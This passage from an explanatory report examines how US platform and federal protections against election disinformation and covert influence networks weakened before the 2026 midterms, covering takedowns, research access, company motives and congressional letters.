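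AI has made it easier for covert networks to avoid repeating the same text. An influence-for-hire operation in Israel used AI to write comments suited to each post, which clusters of fake accounts used to make its main accounts look popular. Meta removed 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to the operation. The company found some use of generative AI in every network it described in August, but said that behaviour and technical signals still exposed them. AI-written text does not conceal signals such as shared devices or suspicious logins.

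Working out who ordered a campaign is harder. Technical signals may show that someone ran accounts from China but not whether the Chinese government directed the work. Contractors also hide who is behind a campaign. Meta traced one network in France and Spain to foreign freelancers who were probably working for Russians. A platform can still remove the accounts without knowing who ordered the campaign, because coordinating accounts under false identities breaks its rules.

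Once investigators have mapped a network, the platform removes the network's accounts, Pages, groups and ads. Meta then publishes some of the web addresses and other identifiers it found, so that other companies can search for the same operators. This sharing matters because most networks use several platforms. Meta found one Russian network after OpenAI shared information about it. The operators had invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", and used AI to create analysts who appeared in Instagram videos.

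Covert campaigns often return after a platform removes them. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign known for imitating real news sites, stopped its activity on Meta's platforms in late January 2026 but returned in March with ads aimed at Hungary. Meta says its systems usually block Doppelganger's ads before anyone sees them, but acknowledges that disruption rarely ends such campaigns. A platform that stopped looking after one removal would soon lose the benefit of it.

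### What Meta found, and when it told the public

Meta has reported on covert influence networks since 2017, but less often in recent years. Meta (2026) lists monthly reports for most of 2020 and 2021, and quarterly ones from 2022. It published reports in February, May and December 2025, and in March and August 2026. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it moved to a half-yearly schedule because of European reporting duties.

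The change has reduced what voters can learn before an election. Meta published six reports or announcements about deceptive networks in September and October 2020, before the presidential election. In September 2022, six weeks before the midterms, it announced that it had removed networks from China and Russia. The August 2026 report mainly covers the first half of that year, so it could not include networks Meta found in the last two months of the campaign. Meta can still announce an urgent case separately.

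The reports do not show a similar decline in the number of networks. Pitt Cyber records six in the August 2024 quarterly report. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) described three, from Benin, Ghana and China, and the next quarter's report described another three, from Iran, China and Romania. In August 2026 Meta gave account totals for twelve networks, about the same rate as six in a quarter. Five of the twelve included people in the United States among their targets.

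These counts are a rough guide to Meta's effort because they also depend on how many networks operators create and which ones Meta decides to describe. The number of accounts in a network is also a poor guide to its audience. The 31 Instagram accounts in the Iranian network had about 79,400 followers in total, while the Burke Institute's Pages and Instagram accounts had about 200 each. Meta did not report how many people saw the posts, and followers can be fake.

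Spending varied just as widely. The Romanian network's Pages had only 18,300 followers, but its operators spent about $177,000 on ads, according to Security Affairs' *Meta stopped covert operations from Iran, China, and Romania spreading propaganda*. Investigators can also trace payments, but this case shows that a network can buy a lot of advertising before Meta removes it.

Other platforms also report on covert networks. In May 2024, TikTok announced a new transparency report on influence attempts. Google was still publishing quarterly bulletins in 2025, listing the YouTube channels it had closed and the campaigns behind them. X has the weakest recent record of the large platforms.

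### X's 200,000 accounts and the end of state-media labels

On August 28, 2026, news outlets reported that X had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them posted about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and the profits of data-centre companies. X said it had "identified" the accounts and that it suspends those that break its authenticity policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* described this as a removal, and DiResta called it the company's first public takedown in years.

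X had acted against a foreign network more recently than that description suggests. In July 2024 it suspended nearly 1,000 fake Russian accounts that the Justice Department had identified and publicly described. The 2026 case is therefore better evidence that X's own investigators were looking for such networks.

The figure of 200,000 accounts greatly overstates the size of the political operation, since X singled out only 200 of them for posts on AI and energy. Operators often stockpile accounts to use or sell later. In the same month, Meta reported removing about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan, which it believed someone was storing until they were old enough to look credible. Neither total measures how many voters the accounts reached.

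X also stopped identifying openly government-run media. In 2020 Twitter began labelling state-affiliated outlets, so that a reader who saw a post from Russia's RT could see its connection to the Russian government. The labels helped people notice when a supposedly independent account was repeating a government outlet's story, though they did not expose covert networks. Twitter removed all of them in April 2023, after a dispute over its labelling of NPR, the American public broadcaster.

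Meta, by contrast, became stricter with Russian state media. It had begun labelling state-controlled media on Facebook in June 2020, and in September 2024 it banned Russian state media networks for deceptive practices. That month YouTube banned the channel of Tenet Media, an American company with ties to Russia. On X, however, readers had less help recognising state media in 2026 than in 2020 or 2022.

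### The federal offices that sent tips

Government agencies can find networks that platforms would miss. Intelligence officers may intercept an operator's messages, and criminal investigators can obtain bank records or email accounts with a warrant. On the eve of the 2018 midterms, American law enforcement told Facebook about accounts with suspected foreign links. Facebook quickly blocked about 30 Facebook and 85 Instagram accounts. A platform may also be able to use such a tip to find more accounts in its own data.

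The main FBI channel was its Foreign Influence Task Force, which the first Trump administration created after Russia's efforts in 2016. It investigated foreign deception and shared information with state and local officials and social media companies, as Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) describes. Three other offices did related work. The changes all came between February and August 2025:

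| Office | Its work on foreign influence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated operations and shared leads with platforms | Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered its closure in a memo of February 5, 2025 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Watched for foreign disinformation about elections and advised election offices | Acting director Bridget Bean paused its election security work in a memo of February 14, 2025 |
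| State Department's counter-disinformation office | Coordinated responses to foreign propaganda | Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced its closure on April 16, 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Combined intelligence on foreign influence campaigns | National intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard announced on August 20, 2025 that her office would scale it back |

The State Department's work had begun to shrink before Trump returned to office. Its original unit, the Global Engagement Center, closed in December 2024 because Congress had not renewed its authority. Rubio closed the smaller office that took over some of its staff. Gabbard's office moved many of the Foreign Malign Influence Center's duties elsewhere, which the Brennan Center says split up the work. CISA lost about a third of its workforce, including more than a dozen people who had reportedly monitored foreign disinformation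 in elections.

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that the administration argued these programmes curtailed free speech. Critics had accused officials of using platforms to censor Americans, and the dispute also reached the courts. In 2020, for example, the Global Engagement Center sent 15 election tips to the Election Integrity Partnership, the research coalition that DiResta helped to run. Thirteen of them mentioned foreign state media. The researchers thought only nine of the 15 were worth raising with a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what the partnership sent. None of the tips asked for anyone's removal, according to DiResta, who has an interest in defending the project but links to the full documents.

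In 2020, CISA had also forwarded local officials' reports of false voting information to platforms. It stopped before the 2022 midterms, so that loss is not new. The FBI paused its sharing during a court case in 2023 but resumed it in 2024, so the closure of its task force is a reduction from 2024 as well as from the earlier elections.

Federal offices also warned the public directly. On October 31, 2024, a video appeared in which a man claimed to be a Haitian immigrant who had voted several times in Georgia. The next day, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said in a joint statement that Russian operators had staged it. With four days left before the election, platforms and newsrooms did not have to prove the video's origin themselves. Each of the three agencies has since closed or cut back the team most directly responsible for this work.

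There is little public evidence that federal tips about influence networks still reached platforms before the 2026 midterms. In July, the Brennan Center urged the government to alert companies to what it was seeing. In August, Meta credited its own investigations with finding three of the nine networks in its main case studies and OpenAI with a fourth, but did not explain how it found the other five. It did not mention a federal tip in any of the nine, though agencies may have sent information that Meta chose not to disclose.

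Officials and Meta still worked together against fraud. In an operation with the Justice Department, Thai police and other companies, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts and other assets and shared intelligence that contributed to 63 arrests. The legal and technical means of sharing leads evidently still existed, but the FBI team responsible for sharing leads about foreign political deception was gone.

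Intelligence agencies also continued to collect information. In October, people familiar with their work told Bloomberg that Russia, China and Iran were running influence campaigns around the midterms. Anonymous briefings to reporters can alert the public but do not give a platform the account names or internet addresses it needs to begin a search. Asked about the cuts, a White House spokeswoman said the administration was protecting elections by prosecuting crimes and securing infrastructure, but she did not address the tracking of fake accounts.

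AI companies have taken over a small part of this role. OpenAI and Anthropic can see when operators use their chatbots to plan campaigns or write posts, and both publish reports on the accounts they close. Information from the companies helped expose the Burke Institute network. However, they cannot see operators who run AI models on their own computers, and they lack the FBI's power to obtain bank records.

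### What outside researchers could once see

Independent researchers compared activity across platforms and checked the companies' claims. From 2019 to 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations, many based on posts that platforms had removed and then shared with its researchers. The researchers, including DiResta, could examine whom the accounts impersonated and whether anyone had noticed them. Some of the operations they studied were American, including one run by Pentagon contractors.

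On October 26, 2022, shortly before the last midterms, Twitter gave researchers data on six networks aimed at the American vote, three from China and three from Iran. Stanford and the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, published their analysis on November 1, a week before election day. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84 per cent, had no likes. Because Twitter had shared the data, the public could learn before voting that the networks existed and that most of their posts had failed.

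Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after it shared those data. At the time, approved academics could collect up to 10 million tweets a month for free. In early 2023 the company ended free research access and offered 10,000 posts a month for $100, or a million for $5,000. It doubled the price of the cheaper plan in 2024. At that plan's original limit of 10,000 posts a month, collecting as many posts as the six networks had produced would have taken almost six years.

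Collecting posts without paying carries a legal risk. Since November 2024, X's terms have required anyone who views more than a million posts in a day to pay $15,000 per million. A university team tracking rumours in one congressional district often cannot afford the expensive data that large companies can buy. The price also makes it harder to take the random samples researchers need to estimate a rumour's share of all posts.

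Meta closed CrowdTangle, its best-known research tool, on August 14, 2024, less than twelve weeks before the presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used it to search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see which were gaining attention. If the same story about missing ballots appeared on dozens of local Pages in one hour, a reporter could notice and ask who ran those Pages.

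Meta's replacement, the Content Library, shows how many times people viewed a post, which CrowdTangle did not. But researchers have to apply for access, most commercial newsrooms do not qualify, and users must analyse much of the data inside a restricted system. It suits an academic study over several months better than a reporter's search on election night. CrowdTangle closed before the autumn of 2024, so its loss leaves protections weaker than in 2020 and 2022, but not weaker than in the last presidential campaign.

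European researchers have a legal route to platform data that Americans lack. Under the Digital Services Act, they can ask a national regulator to approve a project and require a very large platform to supply data, including nonpublic data. This provision took full effect in October 2025. A separate provision covers public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to it.

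Even in Europe, researchers have this right only if they show that their project concerns risks to the European Union, protect the data and have no commercial interest in the work. They could use it to study fake accounts before a German election, but not solely to find out what content reached voters in Ohio.

Besides the loss of free data access, the *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media mentions a difficult funding environment and researchers becoming targets for their work. Stanford cut back its observatory in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional investigation. Even if X restored free access, rebuilding experienced teams would take time.

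### Measuring eleven false stories about Zelenskyy

Some researchers have found ways to work with less data. At Clemson University, Patrick Warren, Darren Linvill and colleagues studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign known for staged videos and fabricated news reports. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) noted that governments had publicly attributed the campaign to Russian military intelligence by September 2026. The Clemson study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Dean Jackson interviewed Warren and Linvill about it for *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

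The campaign relies on what the researchers call narrative laundering, which means spreading a false story while hiding its origin. Its operators invent a story, place it online, and then use influencers to introduce it to communities likely to believe it. If the plan works, ordinary people repeat the story without knowing where it came from. One example claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1 million on Cartier jewellery. It appeared on the website of a Nigerian newspaper, according to Clemson News' *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*.

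The researchers chose 11 stories about Volodymyr Zelenskyy's supposed corruption, spread over about a year and a half. Each involved an unusual word that people had rarely used in posts about him before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". This let the researchers measure a story's share of the conversation on X:

share = posts that mention both Zelenskyy and the story's keyword ÷ all posts that mention Zelenskyy

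To take an invented example, if 500,000 posts mentioned Zelenskyy in a week and 40,000 of them also mentioned a yacht, the share would be 8 per cent. The researchers measured this share for several weeks before each story appeared, when it was close to zero, and again afterwards. Most of this work required only counts, which commercial monitoring services can supply, rather than the text of millions of posts. The researchers read a large sample in full to check that the keywords picked up the right stories.

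On average, a story accounted for about 8 per cent of the conversation about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared. That is a large share for an invented purchase, especially when the war was producing plenty of real news about him. Linvill argues that Storm-1516's operators may care more about changing what people discuss than what they believe. Politicians who see a rumour everywhere may conclude that many voters believe it, even if few do.

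The study did not measure belief or votes. A post that mocked or corrected the yacht story would contain the same keywords as one that endorsed it. The 11 stories were also well documented, so they may have spread further than the campaign's less noticed false stories. They were about a foreign president, so their average cannot be applied to a candidate for Congress.

The result still differs sharply from the 2022 data, in which most of the fake networks' tweets got no likes. Storm-1516 reached people through influencers who already had audiences, whereas the 2022 operators mostly tried to attract attention with fake accounts. Using influencers also makes enforcement harder, because Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour depends on false identities, and an influencer who repeats a Russian story under their own name has not used one. A platform may need to prove a hidden payment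 before it can act, and the evidence is more likely to be in bank records than in the platform's own login records.

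## Why the companies changed course and how they answered their critics

The companies mostly described their cuts as corrections of earlier mistakes. They said they had removed too many posts, relied on biased fact-checkers and left too little room for political speech. Critics blamed cost-cutting, fear of legal trouble or a wish to please Donald Trump. The companies made the cuts between January 2022 and November 2025, so the timing of some cuts rules out some of these explanations.

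### The reasons the companies gave

Meta gave the fullest account on January 7, 2025, when Zuckerberg said in a video that the company would focus on "reducing mistakes, simplifying our policies and restoring free expression", as Fox News reported. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, told Fox News that this was a chance to "reset the balance in favor of free expression". According to PBS, Meta said that the fact-checkers had their own biases and had ended up checking too much. Zuckerberg also ended restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender, calling those restrictions "out of touch with mainstream discourse", according to Axios' *Meta eliminating fact-checking to combat "censorship"* (2025). He said he would move the American review team from California to Texas, where he expected people to worry less about its bias.

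Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been wrong. That is a reason to scan less or to require more certainty before removing a post, but it has little bearing on the decision to end fact-checking, since fact-checkers' ratings led only to labels and demotion.

Demotion could also go wrong. In October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, Facebook reduced the reach of a New York Post article about Hunter Biden's laptop while it waited for fact-checkers to review it. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the article was not Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it. This is a strong example for people who favour lighter moderation, because a measure meant to protect an election limited accurate reporting about a candidate's family.

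Bias is harder to establish. Mosleh and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that Twitter had suspended users who shared a pro-Trump hashtag in 2020 about 4.4 times as often as users who shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites' quality. A politically neutral rule can therefore produce very unequal penalties. The study covered suspensions on Twitter, so it does not show whether Meta's fact-checkers were fair in choosing what to check.

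YouTube made a narrower argument in June 2023, when it stopped removing claims about the 2020 result. It accepted that the removals had curbed some misinformation, but said they could also limit political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. It gave no figures to support this. In September 2023, Musk confirmed cuts to X's election integrity team, writing that the team had been "undermining election integrity".

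### Cost-cutting

The companies made many of the cuts in late 2022 and 2023 to save money. When Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's staff in November 2022, he said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs that month and another 10,000 in March 2023, together about a quarter of its workforce. Google announced 12,000 in January 2023. Trust and safety staff lost their jobs along with engineers and recruiters.

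Cost was only part of the reason for the cuts in those years. The New York Times reported that Meta's core election team had lost most of its people by June 2022, five months before the company's first mass layoffs. If that report was right, Meta had already decided that elections needed fewer people.

Saving money is an even weaker explanation for the end of fact-checking. By 2022, Meta said it had spent more than $100 million on fact-checking worldwide since 2016. Even if it had spent that $100 million in a single year, that would have been less than 0.2 per cent of its 2024 profit of about $62 billion. Replacing human reviewers with AI could save much more, although Meta's stated reason for that change is the models' accuracy.

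### *Murthy v. Missouri* and the legal risk

In May 2022 Missouri and Louisiana filed the lawsuit that became *Murthy v. Missouri*, arguing that Biden administration officials had pushed platforms to suppress lawful posts about COVID-19 and elections. On July 4, 2023, a federal judge in Louisiana barred many officials from urging platforms to remove protected speech. The Supreme Court suspended the order that October, and in June 2024 it ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown the kind of injury required to sue.

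The plaintiffs had to connect the removal of their own posts to particular government requests, and the majority found that they had not. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had "independent incentives to moderate content" and had often used their own judgment. The Court did not decide when persuasion by officials becomes unlawful coercion. Three dissenting justices thought that the White House had unlawfully coerced Facebook.

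The plaintiffs had sued officials, not platforms, so no company risked punishment in the case for having a rule against false election claims. Five days after the ruling, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a majority of the justices wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to carry and how to arrange them. The law thus gave companies little reason to drop their own rules. The lawsuit had a clearer effect on the government, as the FBI paused its tips to platforms while the case was pending.

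Companies faced the cost and embarrassment of investigations. After Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, Jim Jordan, the new chair of the Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and others for their communications with the government about content moderation. A company that removed fewer political posts would have fewer decisions to defend before the committee.

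### Republican pressure before and after Trump's return

In August 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan that officials had been wrong to press Meta to remove COVID-19 posts. He also disclosed that Meta no longer demoted posts in the United States while waiting for a fact-checker's verdict. Republican pressure therefore plausibly explains that cut, which came before the 2024 presidential election.

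The pressure on the companies grew around the 2024 election. In a book published that September, Trump wrote that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he did anything illegal during the campaign. In November Brendan Carr, whom Trump chose days later to lead the Federal Communications Commission, accused Meta and other companies of belonging to a "censorship cartel". He also raised Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. Meta was due to go on trial in April 2025 in a federal antitrust case that could have forced it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

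After Trump's victory, Meta's executives moved quickly to repair strained relations with conservatives, as Isaac and Schleifer (2025) reported in *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*. Shortly before the January announcement, Meta promoted Kaplan, a Republican, and gave a board seat to Dana White, a close friend of Trump, according to Global News' *Meta nixing fact-checking teams on its U.S. platforms. Why?* (2025). Zuckerberg linked the decision to the changed political climate, as Sanders and Catalanello (2025) noted in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*. He called the election a "cultural tipping point". When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, he replied, "Probably." His answer shows what he believed, and he had an interest in taking credit.

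On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order called "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". It forbade federal officials from unconstitutionally abridging Americans' speech and told the attorney general to investigate the Biden administration's conduct. The order placed no duty on platforms and came 13 days after Meta's announcement. A month later, the Federal Trade Commission invited people to report platforms that had banned them or limited their reach. *An Open Letter to Tech Companies*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, accuses the Trump administration of itself pressing companies to limit their work against disinformation.

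The companies also settled lawsuits that Trump had brought in 2021 after they suspended his accounts over the attack on the Capitol. Meta agreed to pay $25 million in January 2025, X reportedly about $10 million in February, and YouTube $24.5 million in September. Of this money, $22 million from Meta went to Trump's presidential library and $22 million from YouTube went towards a White House ballroom. The suits looked weak, because the First Amendment restrains the government rather than private companies, and a judge had dismissed the suit against X, then called Twitter, in 2022. The companies could easily afford the payments, so the settlements are better evidence that they wanted good relations with the president than that they feared losing in court.

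| Decision | Date | What came too late to cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter stops acting on claims that the 2020 election was stolen | January 2022 | Musk's purchase, the *Murthy* lawsuit, the Republican House, Trump's return |
| Meta lets sponsors claim in ads that the 2020 election was stolen | November 2022 | The Republican House, Trump's return |
| YouTube stops removing such claims | June 2, 2023 | The July 2023 court order, Trump's return |
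| Meta stops demoting posts that await a fact-check | August 2024 | Trump's return |
| Meta announces the end of American fact-checking | January 7, 2025 | The executive order, the settlements |
| YouTube lets banned creators apply to return | September 23, 2025 | Its own settlement, six days later |

The administration that took office in 2025 cannot explain the cuts of 2022 and 2023. Politics fits the timing of Meta's January 2025 decision better than cost or the courts do, but the timing doesn't show whether Zuckerberg gave in to pressure or welcomed a chance to do what he already preferred. YouTube announced its offer to creators in a letter from its parent company's lawyers to Jordan's committee, whose members had demanded the change. The letter also criticised the Biden administration's pressure.

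### What the platforms promised for the midterms

Meta published its plan on February 19, 2026, almost nine months before the vote, and emphasised help for voters. It promised notices at the top of people's feeds, in a second language for those who use one on Facebook, and links to state websites when people search for election terms. It said state and local officials had sent more than a billion notifications through its Voting Alerts. It kept its block on new political ads in the final week of the campaign. In June it said a new "About this ad" tool would give information about ads it detected were made with other companies' AI tools.

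Meta's 2026 election plan lacks measures described in its earlier plans. Meta listed fact-checkers in its 2024 plan but had since replaced them with community notes for American users. In 2022 it said it was working with federal partners, including CISA, and described extra account security for candidates. The 2026 plan mentions state and local officials but no federal partners, and it does not mention security for candidates' accounts. Meta could still have provided that security without announcing it.

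Americans can still reach professional fact-checkers through WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Meta's general elections page lists the United States among nearly 50 countries where WhatsApp users can send a suspicious message to a fact-checking organisation and receive an article in reply. This helps only people who already have doubts and ask, and it does not add labels to Facebook posts, however many people read them.

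Google's September 9 plan covered YouTube, its search engine and its chatbot. Richardson promised polling places and deadlines from official data, live results from the Associated Press, and automatic labels on AI-made YouTube videos. She said Google would enforce its voting rules "consistently regardless of political affiliation" and that it still shared its findings on influence operations with government officials. Much of the plan concerned security, including free protection for election websites against floods of traffic meant to knock them offline. It did not cover how YouTube would treat false claims about who had won. Richardson also promised new limits on misleading election images, but by October Gemini's images no longer had a visible watermark.

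TikTok announced its plan on October 5, when early voting had already begun in some states. *TikTok outlines US election preparations* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company promised an Election Center for voters, a "Mission Control Center" for its staff, extra safeguards for officials' accounts, and more monitoring of influence operations, false information and misleading AI content. TikTok also said it would work with its partner Oracle to review the security of all new code before it reached Americans. Such reviews address the fear that someone could tamper with the app, which was central to the dispute over TikTok's Chinese ownership, but they do little about false claims that ordinary users post.

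TikTok published its 2022 plan in August of that year. It promised that human fact-checkers would assess posts and that the app would prompt users to "reconsider" sharing unsubstantiated claims (Malay Mail, 2022). Hutchinson's summary of the 2026 plan mentions neither measure, but this is weak evidence that TikTok dropped them, since a short news article leaves out a lot.

X and Snapchat do not appear to have published comparable plans for the midterms, so voters had to rely on their standing rules. None of the plans gave the number of staff assigned to the election or a target that outsiders could check afterwards, such as how quickly the platform would remove a post giving a false voting date.

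### The letters from Congress and the companies' answers

The nineteen House Democrats who wrote to Zuckerberg on August 17 called Meta's approach "inadequate". They recalled that Meta had once invited legislators to its California offices to see its election war rooms, and praised that earlier work as substantial and effective. Besides headcount and budgets, their nine questions covered:

- how Meta treats AI-made political posts that are not ads, and how long it takes to remove the ones it bans
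- whether influencers must disclose who pays them for political content
- when advertisers must disclose AI
- whether election officials have a dedicated channel for reporting false voting claims, and how fast Meta responds
- how Meta enforces its real-name policy and blocks bots
- who must disclose that they control a Page
- what effect community notes have had, compared with fact-checking
- how much content Meta has removed since 2023

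Meta had already answered some of the questions publicly. It had said in February that advertisers must disclose AI use in certain cases, and it states on its elections page that it shows the confirmed owners of Facebook Pages. It had not published the requested information on staff, response times and the effect of notes. That information would reveal the most about whether protection had shrunk.

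The lawmakers' examples were less useful than their questions. Their letter, published by Kevin Mullin's office, cites a fake news bulletin from October 2025 in which an Irish presidential candidate appeared to withdraw. But Meta had kept its fact-checkers outside the United States, so the Irish case doesn't show the effect of losing them. Another example was "Emily Hart", a conservative influencer invented by a medical student in India. Instagram had a rule against fraud but removed the account only after it had drawn millions of views. In the press release *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards*, Graham (2026) added that Meta had recently launched a tool for making deepfakes of users without their consent and soon withdrawn it.

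Meta did not respond when KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, asked about the letter, according to *Bay Area Lawmakers Call Meta’s Content Moderation ‘Inadequate’ Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Jackson, 2026). This does not show whether Meta answered the lawmakers by their September 18 deadline.

Senators Mark Warner and Alex Padilla and Representatives Jim Himes and Joseph Morelle sent the October letter to 25 companies. All four were senior Democrats on the committees that oversee intelligence and elections. According to Silverman, they asked platforms for independent fact-checkers as well as automated tools, and for "continuous auditing" of chatbots' answers about the election. Belmore wrote that Warner described it to reporters as a "fairly testy letter".

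The letter became public about two weeks before election day. That left enough time to change a chatbot's instructions or a ranking weight, but hardly enough to rebuild a fact-checking programme. Warner had already announced appeals to social media, AI and editing-software companies on March 16 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, 2026). In his letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Warner (2026) called voluntary efforts such as the 2024 Munich accord "imperfect" and no substitute for federal legislation, but said they were among the only meaningful measures in place.

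Meta did answer complaints about particular incidents. McSherry reported that it denied deliberate interference and blamed "mistakes" after it suspended the No Kings account in October 2026 and after critics accused it of boosting one candidate in Brazil's presidential election. In January 2025, Meta had used the same word to justify the reduced moderation under which these errors occurred.

### Less moderation, better moderation, or a defence of democracy

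Defenders of lighter moderation think voters should judge political claims for themselves, because a company that decides what is true will sometimes be wrong, and its mistakes will affect millions of people. They can also object to the October letter, in which the four lawmakers asked companies to remove or demote "misleading" election content. That term covers many lawful opinions, and some of the lawmakers could expect to lead powerful committees if their party won. Republicans had objected to similar requests from the Biden White House. A letter without a threat is lawful persuasion, but an executive who expects a subpoena may not feel free to refuse.

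This argument is strongest for disputed accusations and weakest for posts about when or how to vote, because removing a post with the wrong election date doesn't suppress anyone's political opinion. The major platforms still ban such posts, so the practical disagreement is over how hard they should look for them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation shares the concern about wrongful removals, but its answer is to make platforms more accountable for them. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) cite documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta. According to those documents, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time. York and McSherry accept that platforms will keep using automation and argue that accountability must keep pace with it. The foundation has long asked platforms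 to tell people why a post came down, offer a prompt appeal to a person and publish figures on errors. A platform that did this could keep its election rules and still answer the complaint about mistakes. However, it would need to pay for more reviewers, and Meta is moving towards fewer.

Daniel Kreiss and Lorcan Neill of the University of North Carolina want platforms to go further. They borrow the term "militant democracy" from scholars who argued in the 1930s that democracies must defend themselves against movements that use democratic freedoms to seize power. In the interview *Why Social Media Platforms Should Adopt a 'Militant Democracy' Framework* (Hendrix, 2026), they discuss tying platforms' rules to democratic principles, even when the threat to democracy comes from the state. Kreiss told KQED that the companies "benefit from being in democracies" and so have an interest in protecting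 the institutions that made them rich.

Their approach would give a platform a reason to act against a president's false claims about an election. Meta's fact-checkers could never act against such claims. It would also require executives to decide which politicians threaten democracy. Many voters would reject that judgment, and executives might use it to please whichever party held power. The foundation's proposals require less trust in executives because appeals and published error rates are useful whatever the company's politics.

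### Kaplan's departure, the new war rooms and the next Congress

In October 2026, about two weeks before the vote, Kaplan announced that he was leaving Meta after more than 15 years. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, argued in a passage Silverman quoted that Kaplan had won a long fight against moderation and fact-checking and was leaving "because his work is done". Newton rejected another possible explanation, that Meta was preparing to work with Democrats, who looked likely to gain power. Meta announced no return to its old policies when Kaplan left.

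Some evidence suggests that technology companies were thinking about a change of power. Three days before the election, Collins (2026) reported in *Big tech is quietly preparing for Democratic scrutiny* that the companies were trying to protect themselves from investigation.

Staff in the AI developers' war rooms that Newton described on election day have different powers from staff in Facebook's. They can stop some fakes at the source by blocking a type of request or closing the account of someone making them, and they can correct a chatbot's answer about polling hours. They cannot demote a picture once it is on Facebook or find one made with another company's model, so voters still depend on the platforms to deal with those fakes.

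Democrats won both houses of Congress and will gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about the inquiries they plan. It has a category for platforms, privacy and elections, but its newest entries, from late November, concerned the chipmaker Nvidia, so election protections will have to compete for the committees' time. A committee that took up the subject could demand the staffing and budget figures that House Democrats requested in August. It could not order Meta to bring back fact-checking, because the First Amendment protects the company's decisions about how much to moderate.

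## What reached voters in the 2026 campaign

No published data show how much false election content Americans saw on social media in 2026. Only the platforms have full records of who saw which posts, and none appears to have released them for the campaign. Outsiders instead counted false claims, followed individual posts and checked rumours one at a time.

### NewsGuard's count of false claims

By October 26, NewsGuard, a company that monitors falsehoods online, had logged 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Fourteen of the claims alleged election fraud. NewsGuard found some of the claims on 64 websites, in 24 segments on national cable channels, and on over 256 accounts across social media.

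NewsGuard's count does not measure audience size, since each post adds one appearance whether ten people or a million saw it. It also does not show that AI made the content, because NewsGuard included false claims of every kind. The total partly reflects how hard NewsGuard's staff looked.

A week earlier, the count was 382 appearances of 27 claims, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). X's share rose from 55 to 57 per cent over that week, so about 36 of the 50 new appearances were on X. NewsGuard traced 17 claims back to X, up from 14. These are large shares for a platform that far fewer Americans use than Facebook or YouTube. X's real share may be lower, though, because most posts on X are public and easy to search, while a rumour in a private Facebook group is hard for outsiders to find.

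EconoTimes also cited an AFP report that 93.1 per cent of the false midterm claims had no community note. AFP did not explain the calculation, so the percentage could refer to claims or to individual posts. The figure is close to the earlier finding that 91 per cent of posts with a proposed note never received one that raters judged helpful.

A better measure would give more weight to posts that more people saw. For example, if 50 of 1,000 election posts are false, and the false posts average 10,000 views while the true ones average 2,000, false posts make up 5 per cent of the posts but 21 per cent of the views. Fact-checkers have estimated this kind of share in Europe. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes random samples of posts on six platforms, weighted by exposure. AI-made content appeared in 24 per cent of the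 misleading posts on TikTok and 19 per cent of those on YouTube, and more than 83 per cent of these AI-made posts had no label. Those findings cover European users and many subjects besides elections. No comparable estimate appears to exist for the American campaign.

### The fake video of James Talarico

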